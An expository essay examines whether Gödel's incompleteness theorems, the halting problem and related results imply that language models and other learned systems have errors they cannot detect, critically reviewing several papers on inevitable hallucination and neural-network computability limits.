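# Gödel's theorems, unknown unknowns and statistical learners

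## What the objection says and what the theorems prove

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his incompleteness theorems, which set limits on what a system of axioms and rules can prove. Five years later Alan Turing found a related limit on what computer programs can decide, and other logicians added more. People often cite these results to support a much broader claim, that anything which draws conclusions, whether by logical rules or from data, has gaps it cannot detect. Many who make the claim today are thinking of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. How much of the claim is right depends on the conditions of each theorem, which people who cite the theorems often leave out.

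The gaps are usually called "unknown unknowns", a phrase that Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made famous in 2002. An unknown unknown is a gap that a reasoner does not know it has, whereas a known unknown is a question that the reasoner can state and knows it cannot answer.

That covers two different situations. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads chest X-rays and chooses among three answers: healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis. In the first situation, the patient has tuberculosis, but the program may answer "pneumonia" with a probability of 99%. This is a confident error on a question the program can represent. The right answer was on its list, and more cases of the same sort might correct the error. In the second, the patient has a disease that isn't on the list, so weighing the three answers more carefully won't help. If the program had answered "I don't know" in either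 case, the gap would have been a known unknown.

### Systems that prove and systems that learn

A formal system consists of axioms, which are the statements it starts from, and rules of inference, which derive new statements from those already proved. A program must be able to check whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A program can therefore also list everything the system proves by going through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and keeping the ones that are correct proofs.

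Popular accounts tend to describe the theorems as requiring a finite list of axioms, as *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) does, but this is stricter than necessary. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has infinitely many axioms, and Gödel's theorems still cover it because a program can check whether any given statement is one of them. The theorems also cover ZFC, the axioms of set theory on which mathematicians can base most of their subject.

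A formal system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. It is consistent if it never proves both, and sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency, and Scott Aaronson's *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* gives an example. If we add to a consistent system the axiom that the original system is inconsistent, the new system asserts something false, but no contradiction follows from it.

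A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from hand-written rules. Neural networks are the main example. Before the fitting starts, the designers choose a hypothesis class, which is the set of patterns the learning method can select from. If the class contains only straight lines, the method returns a straight line however curved the data are. In the X-ray program, the designers fixed the list of three diagnoses in advance.

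Learned models usually give probabilities. A model is calibrated if those probabilities match how often its predictions come true, so that about 80% of the predictions to which it gives 80% are correct. A calibrated model can still be wrong about any particular case. It may also abstain by answering "I don't know".

### Gödel's two theorems and a contrary program

Gödel's first theorem, in the improved form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, applies to any system that is formal in the sense above, is consistent, and contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Every such system is incomplete, which means that its language contains statements the system neither proves nor refutes. Logicians call these statements independent of the system.

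The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* identifies the necessary arithmetic as Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. A system about something else, such as sets, qualifies if Q can be translated into it. Some systems that don't meet this condition are complete, including arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, the elementary theory of the real numbers, which has both operations, and elementary Euclidean geometry. None of these is trivial, so a system can be complex in the everyday sense without meeting the condition.

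Gödel proved his theorem by coding statements as numbers, which let him build a sentence that in effect refers to itself. Computer scientists have a shorter proof that works directly from computer programs, and one program is enough to show the main idea. Aaronson (2018), in *Incompleteness ex machina*, introduced an essay by Sebastian Oberhoff that derives Gödel's and Rosser's results this way.

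For a formal system F that can express statements about programs, we can write a program C that checks all the proofs of F, one after another. If C finds a proof of the statement "C never halts", it halts. Otherwise it keeps searching. C can refer to itself because the recursion theorem, a standard result, lets any program obtain a copy of its own text. So C halts exactly if F proves that C does not halt.

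Suppose F proves that C never halts. Then C finds the proof and halts. A run that halts has finitely many steps, and F contains enough arithmetic to check them one by one, so F also proves that C halts, which contradicts the first proof. So if F is consistent, it has no proof that C never halts. C therefore runs forever, which makes "C never halts" a true statement that F cannot prove.

To refute the statement, F would have to prove that C halts, which is false. A sound system proves nothing false, so the argument is complete for sound systems. A system that is only consistent might still prove that C halts, because no finite amount of checking would expose the falsehood. Gödel avoided this problem by assuming somewhat more than consistency. Rosser found a way to assume only consistency, and Amit Sahai turned it into a program in a comment on Aaronson's post. The program searches F's proofs,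 halting if it finds a proof that it never halts and looping forever if it finds a proof that it halts. If F contains either proof, the program does the opposite of what F proved, and F can verify this.

No particular statement is unprovable in every formal system. People often summarise the theorems as "there are truths that nobody can prove", which the Stanford entry lists as a common misunderstanding. F has no proof that C never halts, but anyone who accepts that F is consistent has just followed one, and a larger system with the statement as an extra axiom proves it in a single line. That larger system has a contrary program of its own, and so does every consistent formal system that extends it, so none of these systems is complete.

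The second theorem follows because F can carry out most of this reasoning itself. F can prove "if F is consistent, then C never halts". If F could also prove "F is consistent", it would prove that C never halts. C would then find that proof and halt, and F would be inconsistent. So no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* sets out the argument in this form.

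"Enough" means a little more here than before, because the standard proofs need something like primitive recursive arithmetic, which adds a restricted form of mathematical induction to Q. The theorem also holds only for wordings that express consistency in a natural way. With Rosser's artificial definition of "provable", a system can prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency.

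None of this makes the consistency of ordinary mathematics doubtful. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust it. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent from outside the system, using a principle of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

### Truth, halting and what programs do

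Alfred Tarski's theorem concerns truth, not proof. Let F be consistent and contain enough arithmetic, and write ⌜A⌝ for the code number of a sentence A. Then F's own language has no formula Tr(x) for which F proves, for every sentence A, that

$$Tr(\ulcorner A \urcorner) \leftrightarrow A.$$

If F's language could define truth for its own sentences, a method that Gödel's proof also uses would yield a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true". This is the liar paradox, and F would be inconsistent. The restriction to F's own language is essential, since a richer language can define truth for a poorer one. Gödel found a version of this result before he found incompleteness, and it gives a quick argument for incompleteness. The language of arithmetic can define "provable in F" but not "true", so the provable sentences and the true ones are not the same.

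Turing's theorem involves no axioms. The halting problem is to write a program, TestHalt, that takes any program P and any input x and always answers correctly whether P halts on x. CS 70's *Note 11* (2019), from a Berkeley computing course, specifies that TestHalt must work for all possible inputs. No such program exists. Given TestHalt, one could write a program that takes the text of a program P, uses TestHalt to check whether P halts on its own text, and then loops forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. When this program runs on its own text, TestHalt's answer about it is wrong.

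The theorem depends on every part of that demand. A program that runs P and reports "yes" if P stops is never wrong, but it never answers if P runs forever. A program that may abstain can be right whenever it answers. But allowing guesses does not always make a problem solvable. In what Aaronson calls the Consistent Guessing Problem, a program has to say whether another program ends by accepting or by rejecting. If the other program runs forever, either answer is acceptable, but the first program must still give one. The same do-the-opposite trick shows that no program can do this.

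In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to nearly every question about what a program does. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting. Suppose a program that never produces output lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite one), and let B be a program that has it. To learn whether P halts on x, we write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then behaves like B. The new program has the property if and only if P halts on x. Rice's theorem covers properties such as "never outputs a false sentence". It doesn't cover "is less than a thousand lines long", which concerns the program's text, or "halts on this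 input within a thousand steps", which anyone can check by running the program for a thousand steps.

### "Independent" and "undecidable"

Logicians use "undecidable" both for a single statement that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor refute and for a family of questions that no program can answer in every case. To avoid confusing the two, this report calls the single statement "independent."

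Goodstein's theorem is an example of independence. It states that certain sequences of whole numbers, which at first grow enormously, eventually reach zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it, so Goodstein's stronger methods were necessary. A computer can still answer correctly whether the theorem is true, because a program that just prints "true" does so. For any single yes-or-no question that has an answer, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is right, even if nobody knows which.

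Therefore only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. One example is the family of questions about whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program answers all of these questions correctly, though many of them are easy to answer individually.

*How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven* (Bischoff, 2026) calls the continuum hypothesis probably the most famous statement that ZFC leaves open. The hypothesis says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The sentence that Gödel constructs for a system is true if the system is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no such indication that the continuum hypothesis is true, and it may be true, false, or neither. So although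 it is independent of ZFC, it is not a known truth that the axioms miss.

The two notions are connected. If a formal system is complete, a program can decide every question in its language by listing theorems until either the statement or its negation turns up. So if no program can answer every question in a family, no sound formal system can settle them all. *Turing Machines and Godel's Theorems* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, derives incompleteness from this in a few lines. A program can list all the programs that ZFC proves do not accept their own text, but no program can list all the programs that in fact do not. If ZFC proves no falsehoods here, every program in the first group is also in the second, so the second must contain at least one program for which ZFC has no such proof.

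A language model can correctly answer that Goodstein's theorem is true, even though the theorem is independent of Peano arithmetic. That answer may not come from anything that deserves to be called a proof.

### The argument, step by step

With the theorems in place, one can write the objection as an argument.

1. Every system that draws conclusions rests on assumptions that it does not itself justify.
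2. A consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and it cannot prove its own consistency.
3. A learned model is a computation, so it shares these limits.
4. Therefore every learned model has gaps that it cannot see.

Few people defend all four steps in one place. The usual support for step 1 is the problem of the criterion, which is much older than Gödel and is traditionally traced to the Greek sceptic Pyrrho. To know that something is true, you need a method of telling. To rely on that method, you need to know that it works, which takes another method, and so on without end. Worley (2021), in the LessWrong forum post *The Problem of the Criterion*, goes through three replies distinguished by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm: accept certain truths without proof, as mathematicians do with axioms; accept a method without proof; or claim no knowledge at all.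 Worley finds that each reply assumes what it ought to establish. He settles for pragmatism, in which people choose the assumptions that serve their purposes, and treats the problem of induction (why past cases should be a guide to future ones) as the same problem in another form.

Worley's post mentions incompleteness only in passing, saying that a self-consistent web of beliefs has to give up total completeness. Elsewhere on LessWrong, people combine the two ideas and argue that no reasoner can justify its starting points and no capable system can certify itself, so observation and reason alone leave some things permanently unsettled. Worley later wrote a book on the theme. A review of it, *Fundamental Uncertainty*, gives the book's thesis as the claim that our knowledge of the truth is uncertain because of this circularity, and that the truth we can know depends on what we care about.

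In a comment on Worley's post, Abram Demski objected that the problem of the criterion lumps several questions together: how to answer a sceptic who demands certainty, whether a chain of justifications may be circular, how knowledge actually arises, and how people should manage their beliefs. If these are treated as one problem, an impossibility proof for one will seem to settle the others. Demski thinks Gödel's theorem applies to knowledge that claims complete certainty, and then only if the theorem's other conditions hold.

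He seems to be right that the link between the two halves of the argument is weak, because neither half depends on the other. The arithmetic of addition alone is complete, yet we still have to accept its axioms without proof. Gödel's theorems apply equally to a system whose axioms nobody doubts. Step 1 also doesn't produce a gap by itself, since an unjustified assumption may well be true.

*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2025) states step 3 almost word for word. It argues that language models work entirely with computable functions and therefore "share the undecidability and incompleteness theorems" that bind formal systems. The inference holds for Turing's theorem, because if no program solves the halting problem, no language model does. It needs a further premise for Gödel's theorem, whose conditions concern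 axioms, proofs and consistency, because a computable function need not have any of these. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of false outputs from language models, omits the conditions and attributes undecidable statements to "any sufficiently complex system". The complete theory of the real numbers is a counterexample.

The leap to step 4, from limits to gaps that a system cannot see, is most common in popular writing. Scientific American's *Even If We Knew Everything That Can Be Known* reports on a conference where the mathematician John Barrow moved from unknown unknowns to the truly unknowable, though he did name conditions for Gödel's theorem. Eric Holloway goes further in Mind Matters' *What Computers Can’t Know*. He measures how unexpected an object is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it. No program can compute this length for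 every object. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print an object whose complexity exceeds the short program's own length. That program would then be shorter than the shortest program that generates the object, which is a contradiction.

Holloway concludes that an AI cannot "expect the unexpected", whereas people can. The theorem is correct, but the contrast with people does not follow from it, because nobody has shown that people can compute Kolmogorov complexity either. Holloway's argument resembles the argument of J.R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that human minds surpass every machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide consensus that the Lucas-Penrose argument fails.

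Buono (2026) gives the boldest version of the argument in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, applying it to AI, law, economics and science. He claims that no finite system can arrive on its own at the theorem that it has limits. His proof assumes that a program can always settle whether a system derives a given statement, reasoning that a program can list all the derivations. Listing them is not enough, because if a statement has no derivation, the search for one never ends. For a consistent formal system that contains Q, no program settles the question in every case. Buono's conclusion also fails for Peano arithmetic, the best-known example, which proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

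That example is awkward for step 4 in general. Given the description of a formal system, a mechanical recipe produces a statement that the system will not settle if it is consistent. The system can express this statement and, given slightly more arithmetic, can prove that if the system is consistent, it does not prove the statement. By the definitions above, this is much closer to a known unknown than to an unknown unknown. Gödel's theorems show that gaps exist, but showing that the gaps are hidden takes further argument.

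Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, are much more careful. They prove that no AI system is at once accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner. They call a system accurate if every answer it gives is correct, though it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assume that it is accurate. It is a human-level reasoner if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

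For any system A, they build a program similar to C. It takes as input another program P and a record of a run of A, and first checks that the record is genuine. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that P halts on every input, the program runs P on that same input and returns a different output. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, this program always halts, and people who trust A can prove this in a few lines. But A can never certify that the program always halts, because the program, given its own text and the record of that certification, would then have to return an output different from its own output.

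The people in this story have one advantage over A, which is that they assume A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan note that this trust may be mistaken. If A is accurate, it cannot give a verdict on the decisive program. If it reports this by answering "don't know", the program is again a known unknown.

### Three strengths of conclusion

The words "has gaps it cannot see" can carry claims of very different strength:

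- Existence: the model errs on at least one question.
- Blindness: the model cannot tell on which questions it errs.
- Incurability: the errors matter in use, and nobody can repair them.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that there will always be specific queries on which a large language model hallucinates, however large it is and however well it is trained. A hallucination ordinarily means a plausible false output, but in this proof it means any mismatch with one chosen function whose outputs count as correct. The proof constructs that function so that every model on a list fails to match it on at least one input.

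A model that must err somewhere need not be blind to its errors. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of 55%, it has erred, but the probability also shows that the answer is uncertain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that a second model, set to check the first, is subject to the same theorem and so also errs somewhere. But it may err on different questions, and a checker is useful precisely when it does.

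*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to calling hallucination incurable. It argues that because hallucination is inevitable, nobody can leave safety-critical decisions to language models alone, without guardrails, knowledge bases or human control. This may be sensible advice, but the inevitability of some error is a poor reason for it. Proving that errors must occur doesn't show how often they occur or how much harm they do. Knowledge bases also contain mistakes, and human supervisors also make them. If being certain to make some error were enough to disqualify a decision-maker, it would disqualify the supervisors too.

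## The case that every computable model must fail somewhere

A neural network need not meet the conditions of Gödel's theorems, so the more careful arguments for universal limits start from the weaker premise that a trained model is a program that returns an output for every input. On this view, every such program answers some questions wrongly, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt. Larger models and more data may reduce the errors but cannot remove them all.

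The position is influential. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) presents the main proofs for it under the heading "The Theoretical Ceiling". *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) notes that Wikipedia and the press also treat the proofs as showing fundamental limitations.

### A truth that differs from every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give the best-known proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Nobody has a formal definition of correctness for the real world, so they work in a "formal world" where a function f gives exactly one correct output for each input. The training data are inputs paired with their correct outputs, such as "A shark is a mammal" with "false". A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it differs from f on at least one input. Taken literally, this definition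 even counts "I don't know" as a hallucination.

In other ways the set-up is generous to the model, which may train on any finite number of examples, all of them correct, for any finite time. The proof then constructs a function that the model still gets wrong. Suppose there are only three models and three inputs, and all outputs are whole numbers:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
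| Model A | **4** | 3 | 4 |
| Model B | 5 | **2** | 4 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | **3** |
| Correct output f | 5 | 3 | 4 |

We get the correct outputs by adding one to each number on the bold diagonal. Model A outputs 4 for input 1, so the correct output is 5. Model B outputs 2 for input 2, so the correct output is 3, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on at least one input. In this table each model is correct on the other two inputs, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

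The same method works for an infinite list of models if a program can generate the list. One such list contains every program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in this group. Further training doesn't exempt a model from the result, because each stage of its training has its own row in the table.

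The order of the rows keeps the construction from being circular. A model's behaviour at each stage depends on examples that come from f, but the stage that follows n training examples never appears before row n + 1, and by then the construction has already fixed the first n correct answers.

Xu and colleagues prove three main theorems:

- Theorem 1: for any list of models that a program can generate, there is a computable function on which every model, at every stage of training, errs at least once.
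- Theorem 2: for any such list, there is a computable function on which every model, at every stage, errs on infinitely many inputs.
- Theorem 3: for any single computable model, there is a computable function on which it errs at every stage, and one on which it errs infinitely often.

For Theorem 2, the correct output for input n must differ from the outputs of all the first n rows. In the table, we can add one to the largest of those outputs, which gives 5, 4 and 5. Model A is then wrong on every input, Model B from input 2 onwards, and Model C on input 3. Theorem 3 follows because a single model is a list with one member. It also covers a model that checks its own answers, since the model and its checking procedure form one program.

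Xu and colleagues give a more concrete case in which a model must learn a ranking, such as an order of films or songs. After seeing how the first 2n items compare, the model must say which of the next two comes first. Whatever it answers, the construction ranks them the opposite way. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument against mechanical methods of prediction.

Xu and colleagues extend their argument to the real world by reasoning that the formal world is part of it and that real language models are computable. They conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real models.

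### Another program gets it right

The function f is computable, so some program answers every question about it correctly. In the table, a program that takes the majority answer of the three models returns 5, 3 and 4, all of which are correct. Xu and colleagues point out that such an ensemble is also a model, so Theorem 3 applies to it too. They are right, but the ensemble fails on a different function. Under Theorem 3, each model fails on a function of its own, which a program can compute by running the model and then changing its answer.

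Xu and colleagues also prove that for any set of computable functions that a program can list, there is a model that learns each of them perfectly from finitely many examples. Such a model can go down the list and use the first function that fits all the examples so far. Every wrong function listed before the right one eventually conflicts with an example, so the model settles on the right one. No model can do this for all computable functions that always give an output, because no program can list exactly those functions.

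So the theorems refute the belief that one model could learn to answer every computable question. Xu and colleagues often limit their claim to this, saying that models will hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers". To show that a model errs on the questions people actually ask, we would also need to know that the true answers to those questions form one of the functions on which it fails, and the theorems give no reason to think they do. In the proof of Theorem 2, the model in row n is wrong on every input from the nth onwards, which doesn't describe the world in which people use chatbots. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) aptly describes such arguments as relying on infinite input spaces and adversarial environments.

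Xu and colleagues have better support in a list of ordinary mathematical problems that exceed a model's computing time. One is Presburger arithmetic, the arithmetic of addition without multiplication. It is complete, so a program can decide every statement in it, but any such program needs at least

$$2^{2^{cn}}$$

steps for some statements of length n, where c is a positive constant. A model that answers every statement in merely exponential time must therefore get some wrong. Nobody constructed this truth to defeat a particular model. On the other hand, a program with more time can answer correctly, and a model that may say "I don't know" need not give a false answer.

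Xu and colleagues' experiments are less convincing as support for the theorems. Between December 2023 and May 2024, they asked five models, including versions of Llama and GPT-4, to list all strings of a given length made from the letters a and b. This takes exponential time, since each extra letter doubles the number of strings. Every model failed by length 7, where the answer has only 128 strings and 896 characters. The failures surprised the researchers because the models could handle much longer texts, which also means that a limit on computing time cannot explain the failures.

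In a second test, the models had to compare binary numbers written in a disguised notation. All five failed, but the test used the ordinary order of the numbers, which a short program can compute, rather than an order built to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, so it doesn't cover errors such as a wrong birthday or an invented reference.

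### Refusals and outside information

Xu and colleagues make two exceptions. A model that never answers never hallucinates, and a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. Once it answers a question outside its training data, it hallucinates "in some formal world", meaning that one can imagine a truth that would make the answer wrong, though the answer may actually be correct.

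Xu and colleagues also say that Theorem 3 does not apply to models that receive information about f from a source other than training examples, such as a database, a search engine or programmed rules. This exemption makes sense for a reference work that contains the answer to the question, because its contents change whenever f changes. The exemption is less clear for a calculator or a code interpreter, which they also mention. A model with a fixed calculator is a larger program, and the same construction yields a function on which that program fails.

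Of the three strengths of conclusion, this proof establishes only existence, meaning that every computable model must fail somewhere. It defines hallucination by whether outputs are correct, regardless of the model's confidence, so it cannot show that a model cannot detect its own errors. It also doesn't show that the errors are impossible to fix, because for each function on which one model fails, another program computes that function perfectly.

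### Gödel, halting and a fixed truth

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee et al., 2024) makes the bolder claim that hallucination follows from the mathematical and logical structure of language models. The paper calls this "Structural Hallucination" and argues that no improvement in architecture, data or fact-checking can eliminate it. It also argues that every stage, from compiling the training data to generating the text, has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination.

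They draw on Gödel's first theorem and on three undecidable problems: whether a program halts, whether it accepts a given input, and whether it accepts any input at all. According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), they cite Gödel to argue that a model cannot verify its responses because its training set is incomplete, and they connect detecting its own hallucinations with the halting problem.

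The appeal to Gödel mixes two meanings of "incomplete". A training set is incomplete if it lacks some facts, and adding them makes it complete. Gödel's kind of incompleteness remains no matter which axioms are added, as long as the system stays formal and consistent. A collection of texts is not a formal system, and the texts almost certainly contradict one another.

The halting problem does show that no perfect fact-checker can exist. If a program could recognise every false statement, we could use it to check "this program halts" for any program, and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. An imperfect fact-checker may still catch most errors, and a cautious one may reply "not sure" when it can't tell. The point about probabilities is also weaker than it sounds, because a non-zero probability can be one in a trillion. Banerjee and colleagues claim that the errors can't be cured,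 but these arguments show only that some errors exist.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* restates the theorems of Xu and colleagues and adds a version using the halting problem. It concedes that the diagonal argument presupposes a truth definable outside the set of models. Its proof that every model errs infinitely often contains a small mistake. The proof sets the correct answer to input k to differ from the answer of the model whose number is the remainder of k divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof guarantees only one error per model. The theorem is still true, and going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on repairs the proof, because each model then comes up infinitely often.

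The halting version of the argument uses the same question for every model, which is whether a given program halts on a given input. Suppose a computable model always answers yes or no and is wrong in only finitely many cases. Then a finite table of the correct answers for those cases exists, even if nobody knows what is in it. The model and the table together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So every computable model that must always answer yes or no is wrong infinitely often. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives a similar proof for models that output probabilities.

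Basing the argument on halting removes the objection that the truth was chosen to defeat one model, because no program can answer all questions about halting, whereas a different program can answer all the questions in Xu and colleagues' construction. But the limit then applies equally to hand-written software, so it isn't specific to learning from data. It also depends on forcing the model to answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) calls it "just the usual undecidability argument" and notes that a system that always abstains trivially avoids hallucination.

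*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also gives a counting argument, which doesn't require diagonalization. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of 40 binary digits. If each string is a yes-or-no question and the answers follow no pattern, writing them all down takes about 1.1 trillion bits. A model that occupies one trillion bits can't store most such answer keys, so it must get some answers wrong. This argument also shows only that errors exist, and a larger model can store the whole key.

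### Good networks that no algorithm can find

The arguments so far concern what a model can compute once it exists. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, ask whether training can produce a good model in the first place. They study problems like the one in an MRI scanner, which takes fewer measurements than there are unknown values in the image. Many images fit the same measurements, so the software needs a rule for choosing one. A common rule picks the x that minimises

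$$\lambda\|x\|_1+\|Ax-y\|_2 .$$

y stands for the measurements and A describes how the scanner produces them from an image. The first term adds up the sizes of the entries of x, which favours images with many zeros, and λ sets its weight. The second term measures how badly x fits the data.

For any finite set of measurements there is a neural network that returns a correct solution for each of them. This is their first theorem. The second concerns training algorithms, which never see A and y exactly. They receive approximations as precise as they like, together with solutions to the approximate problems. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, summarises the theorem in terms of digits. For any whole number K of at least 3, there is a class of problems for which good networks exist, but:

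- no algorithm can train a network that is correct to K digits;
- some algorithm can train one that is correct to K − 1 digits, but any such algorithm may need arbitrarily many training data;
- some algorithm can train one that is correct to K − 2 digits with a fixed number of training data.

Even a randomised algorithm cannot reach K digits with a probability above one half on every problem in the class. The problems are also well-conditioned, so the standard measures of sensitivity to small errors don't reveal the difficulty.

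A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has only two values, x₁ and x₂, and the scanner's reading gives x₁ + a·x₂ = 1. We want the solution with the smallest total size, |x₁| + |x₂|. If a is slightly more than 1, using x₂ alone gives the smallest total, and the solution is close to (0, 1). If a is slightly less than 1, the solution is (1, 0). If a is exactly 1, any split of 1 between the two is equally good.

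Now suppose the algorithm reads *a* digit by digit and sees 1.0000 and so on. It has to stop at some point and give an answer. The digits it has read also fit a value of *a* just above 1 and another just below 1, so it would give the same answer for both. But their solutions are about 1.4 apart, so the answer is at least 0.7 away from one of them. Reading more digits before stopping doesn't help. If the scanner had reported 0.001 instead of 1, the jump would be a thousand times smaller, and the error would show up only in a later digit. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) state this as a general lemma, in which the data for two problems can be arbitrarily close while their solutions stay a fixed distance apart.

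Colbrook and colleagues illustrated the theorem with two types of network, trained on 8,000 samples to recover 20 values from 19 measurements. On the class of problems built to prevent accuracy to the third digit, the networks' errors were about 0.003 and 0.0026. Increasing the precision of the input data from 10 binary digits to 30 did not change these errors at the precision reported.

The result is linked to a paradox that Gödel and Turing identified, but more loosely than a University of Cambridge news release suggests in naming the paradox as its source. Colbrook and colleagues note that their theorem holds even for a machine that can solve the halting problem. The algorithm lacks information, since no finite number of digits is enough to determine which side of the jump a problem is on, and extra computing ability doesn't supply the missing digits.

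This is again an existence result, since for every training algorithm there are problems on which the trained network misses the Kth digit. Colbrook and colleagues come closer to describing blindness when they write that, in such cases, it is typically impossible to check whether an algorithm has failed, so nobody could trust its output even if it succeeded half the time.

These results don't show that the failures are incurable. The same paper describes networks called FIRENETs, which an algorithm can compute under conditions typical of MRI. They are provably stable, and their error shrinks exponentially as they gain layers. Many real image-reconstruction networks are unstable, and some add details that aren't in the patient, but the theorem doesn't show that a limit on computation causes those failures. In his slides, Colbrook draws a more modest conclusion, that theorems about which networks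 exist may have little to do with the networks people produce in practice.

### Classification, training and warning flags

Boche and colleagues extend this line of work to classification, where a program sorts inputs into categories. They assume the inputs are real numbers with unlimited precision. If two categories touch, no algorithm can classify every input correctly, because no finite number of digits is enough to tell an input on the boundary from nearby inputs on either side. If there is a gap between the categories, the task can be easy. For example, a program can tell numbers between 0 and 1 from numbers between 2 and 3 just by checking whether the input is below 1.5.

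Designers who want to catch unknown unknowns often add an answer such as "none of these". In the X-ray example, this would give the program an answer for a disease that isn't on its list. But once the program must answer for every possible image, the gaps between the categories disappear and the boundary problem returns. Boche and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can make this extended classification perfectly.

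A similar obstacle arises in training. For any training algorithm and any number of examples, there is a neural network that the algorithm cannot reconstruct from examples of that network's behaviour, because two networks can behave almost identically while their internal settings have to be far apart. This limit applies only to exact reconstruction. If a small error is acceptable, an algorithm can go through all networks whose settings are fractions until it finds one that matches the training data closely enough, though this is too slow to be practical.

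Their result on warning flags bears most directly on blindness. Suppose no algorithm can solve a problem to a certain accuracy, so we use an approximate method and want a second program to label each input by whether the approximation is accurate there. If the inputs form one connected range, the second program can't switch from "accurate" to "inaccurate" anywhere, because it would have to classify the inputs at the switching point. So it must give every input the same label. That label can't be "accurate", because then the approximate method would solve the problem to the required accuracy, and a program that labels every input "inaccurate" is useless.

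Boche and colleagues infer that no one can guarantee a self-driving car will ask for human help whenever computability limits its performance. They add that nobody knows how much such limits affect performance in practice.

A more limited flag may still be possible. In one of their examples, a smooth curve approximates a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. A program can confirm that the approximation is accurate for inputs far enough from zero and give no answer near the jump. If we treat the missing answer as a warning, the doubtful region becomes a known unknown. The theorem rules out only a flag that is correct for every input, including those at the edge of that region.

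Most of these limits also disappear when data and network settings come from a fixed grid of values, as they do on ordinary computers. Boche and colleagues show that an algorithm can then find a network that matches the training data exactly. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, as with digital images of a given size, a table of correct answers would classify them all, though the table would be too large to store for images of realistic size. But if the original problem involves real numbers and no algorithm can solve it, no algorithm can reliably tell whether the grid version is a faithful substitute.

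### What a survey of impossibility results concludes

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collect more than forty results of this kind and sort them into five groups by cause: limits on deduction, limits on induction, situations that look the same in the data, unavoidable trade-offs, and problems that need too many resources. The theorems of Gödel, Turing and Rice belong to the first group.

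They conclude that limits on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of safety, partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world in which AI systems operate. They think probabilistic guarantees are still attainable, and that the open question is how high the probability must be. They warn that some theorems they survey are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions, and mark several as unproved.

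Rice's theorem still allows proofs that particular programs have particular properties, and developers can choose to use only programs that have such proofs. The point about the physical world is harder to avoid, because a proof covers the program's environment only as far as the assumptions about that environment are true.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also propose a theorem that every agent with limited resources has internal processes of which it is unaware. In their proof sketch, they argue that a process aware of itself would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end, which would take infinite resources. Not every kind of self-knowledge requires this regress, because the recursion theorem lets a finite program obtain a complete copy of its own text. Even if some internal processes go unobserved, a model may still be able to identify which of its answers are likely to be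 wrong.

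## The reply that a learned model is not a formal system

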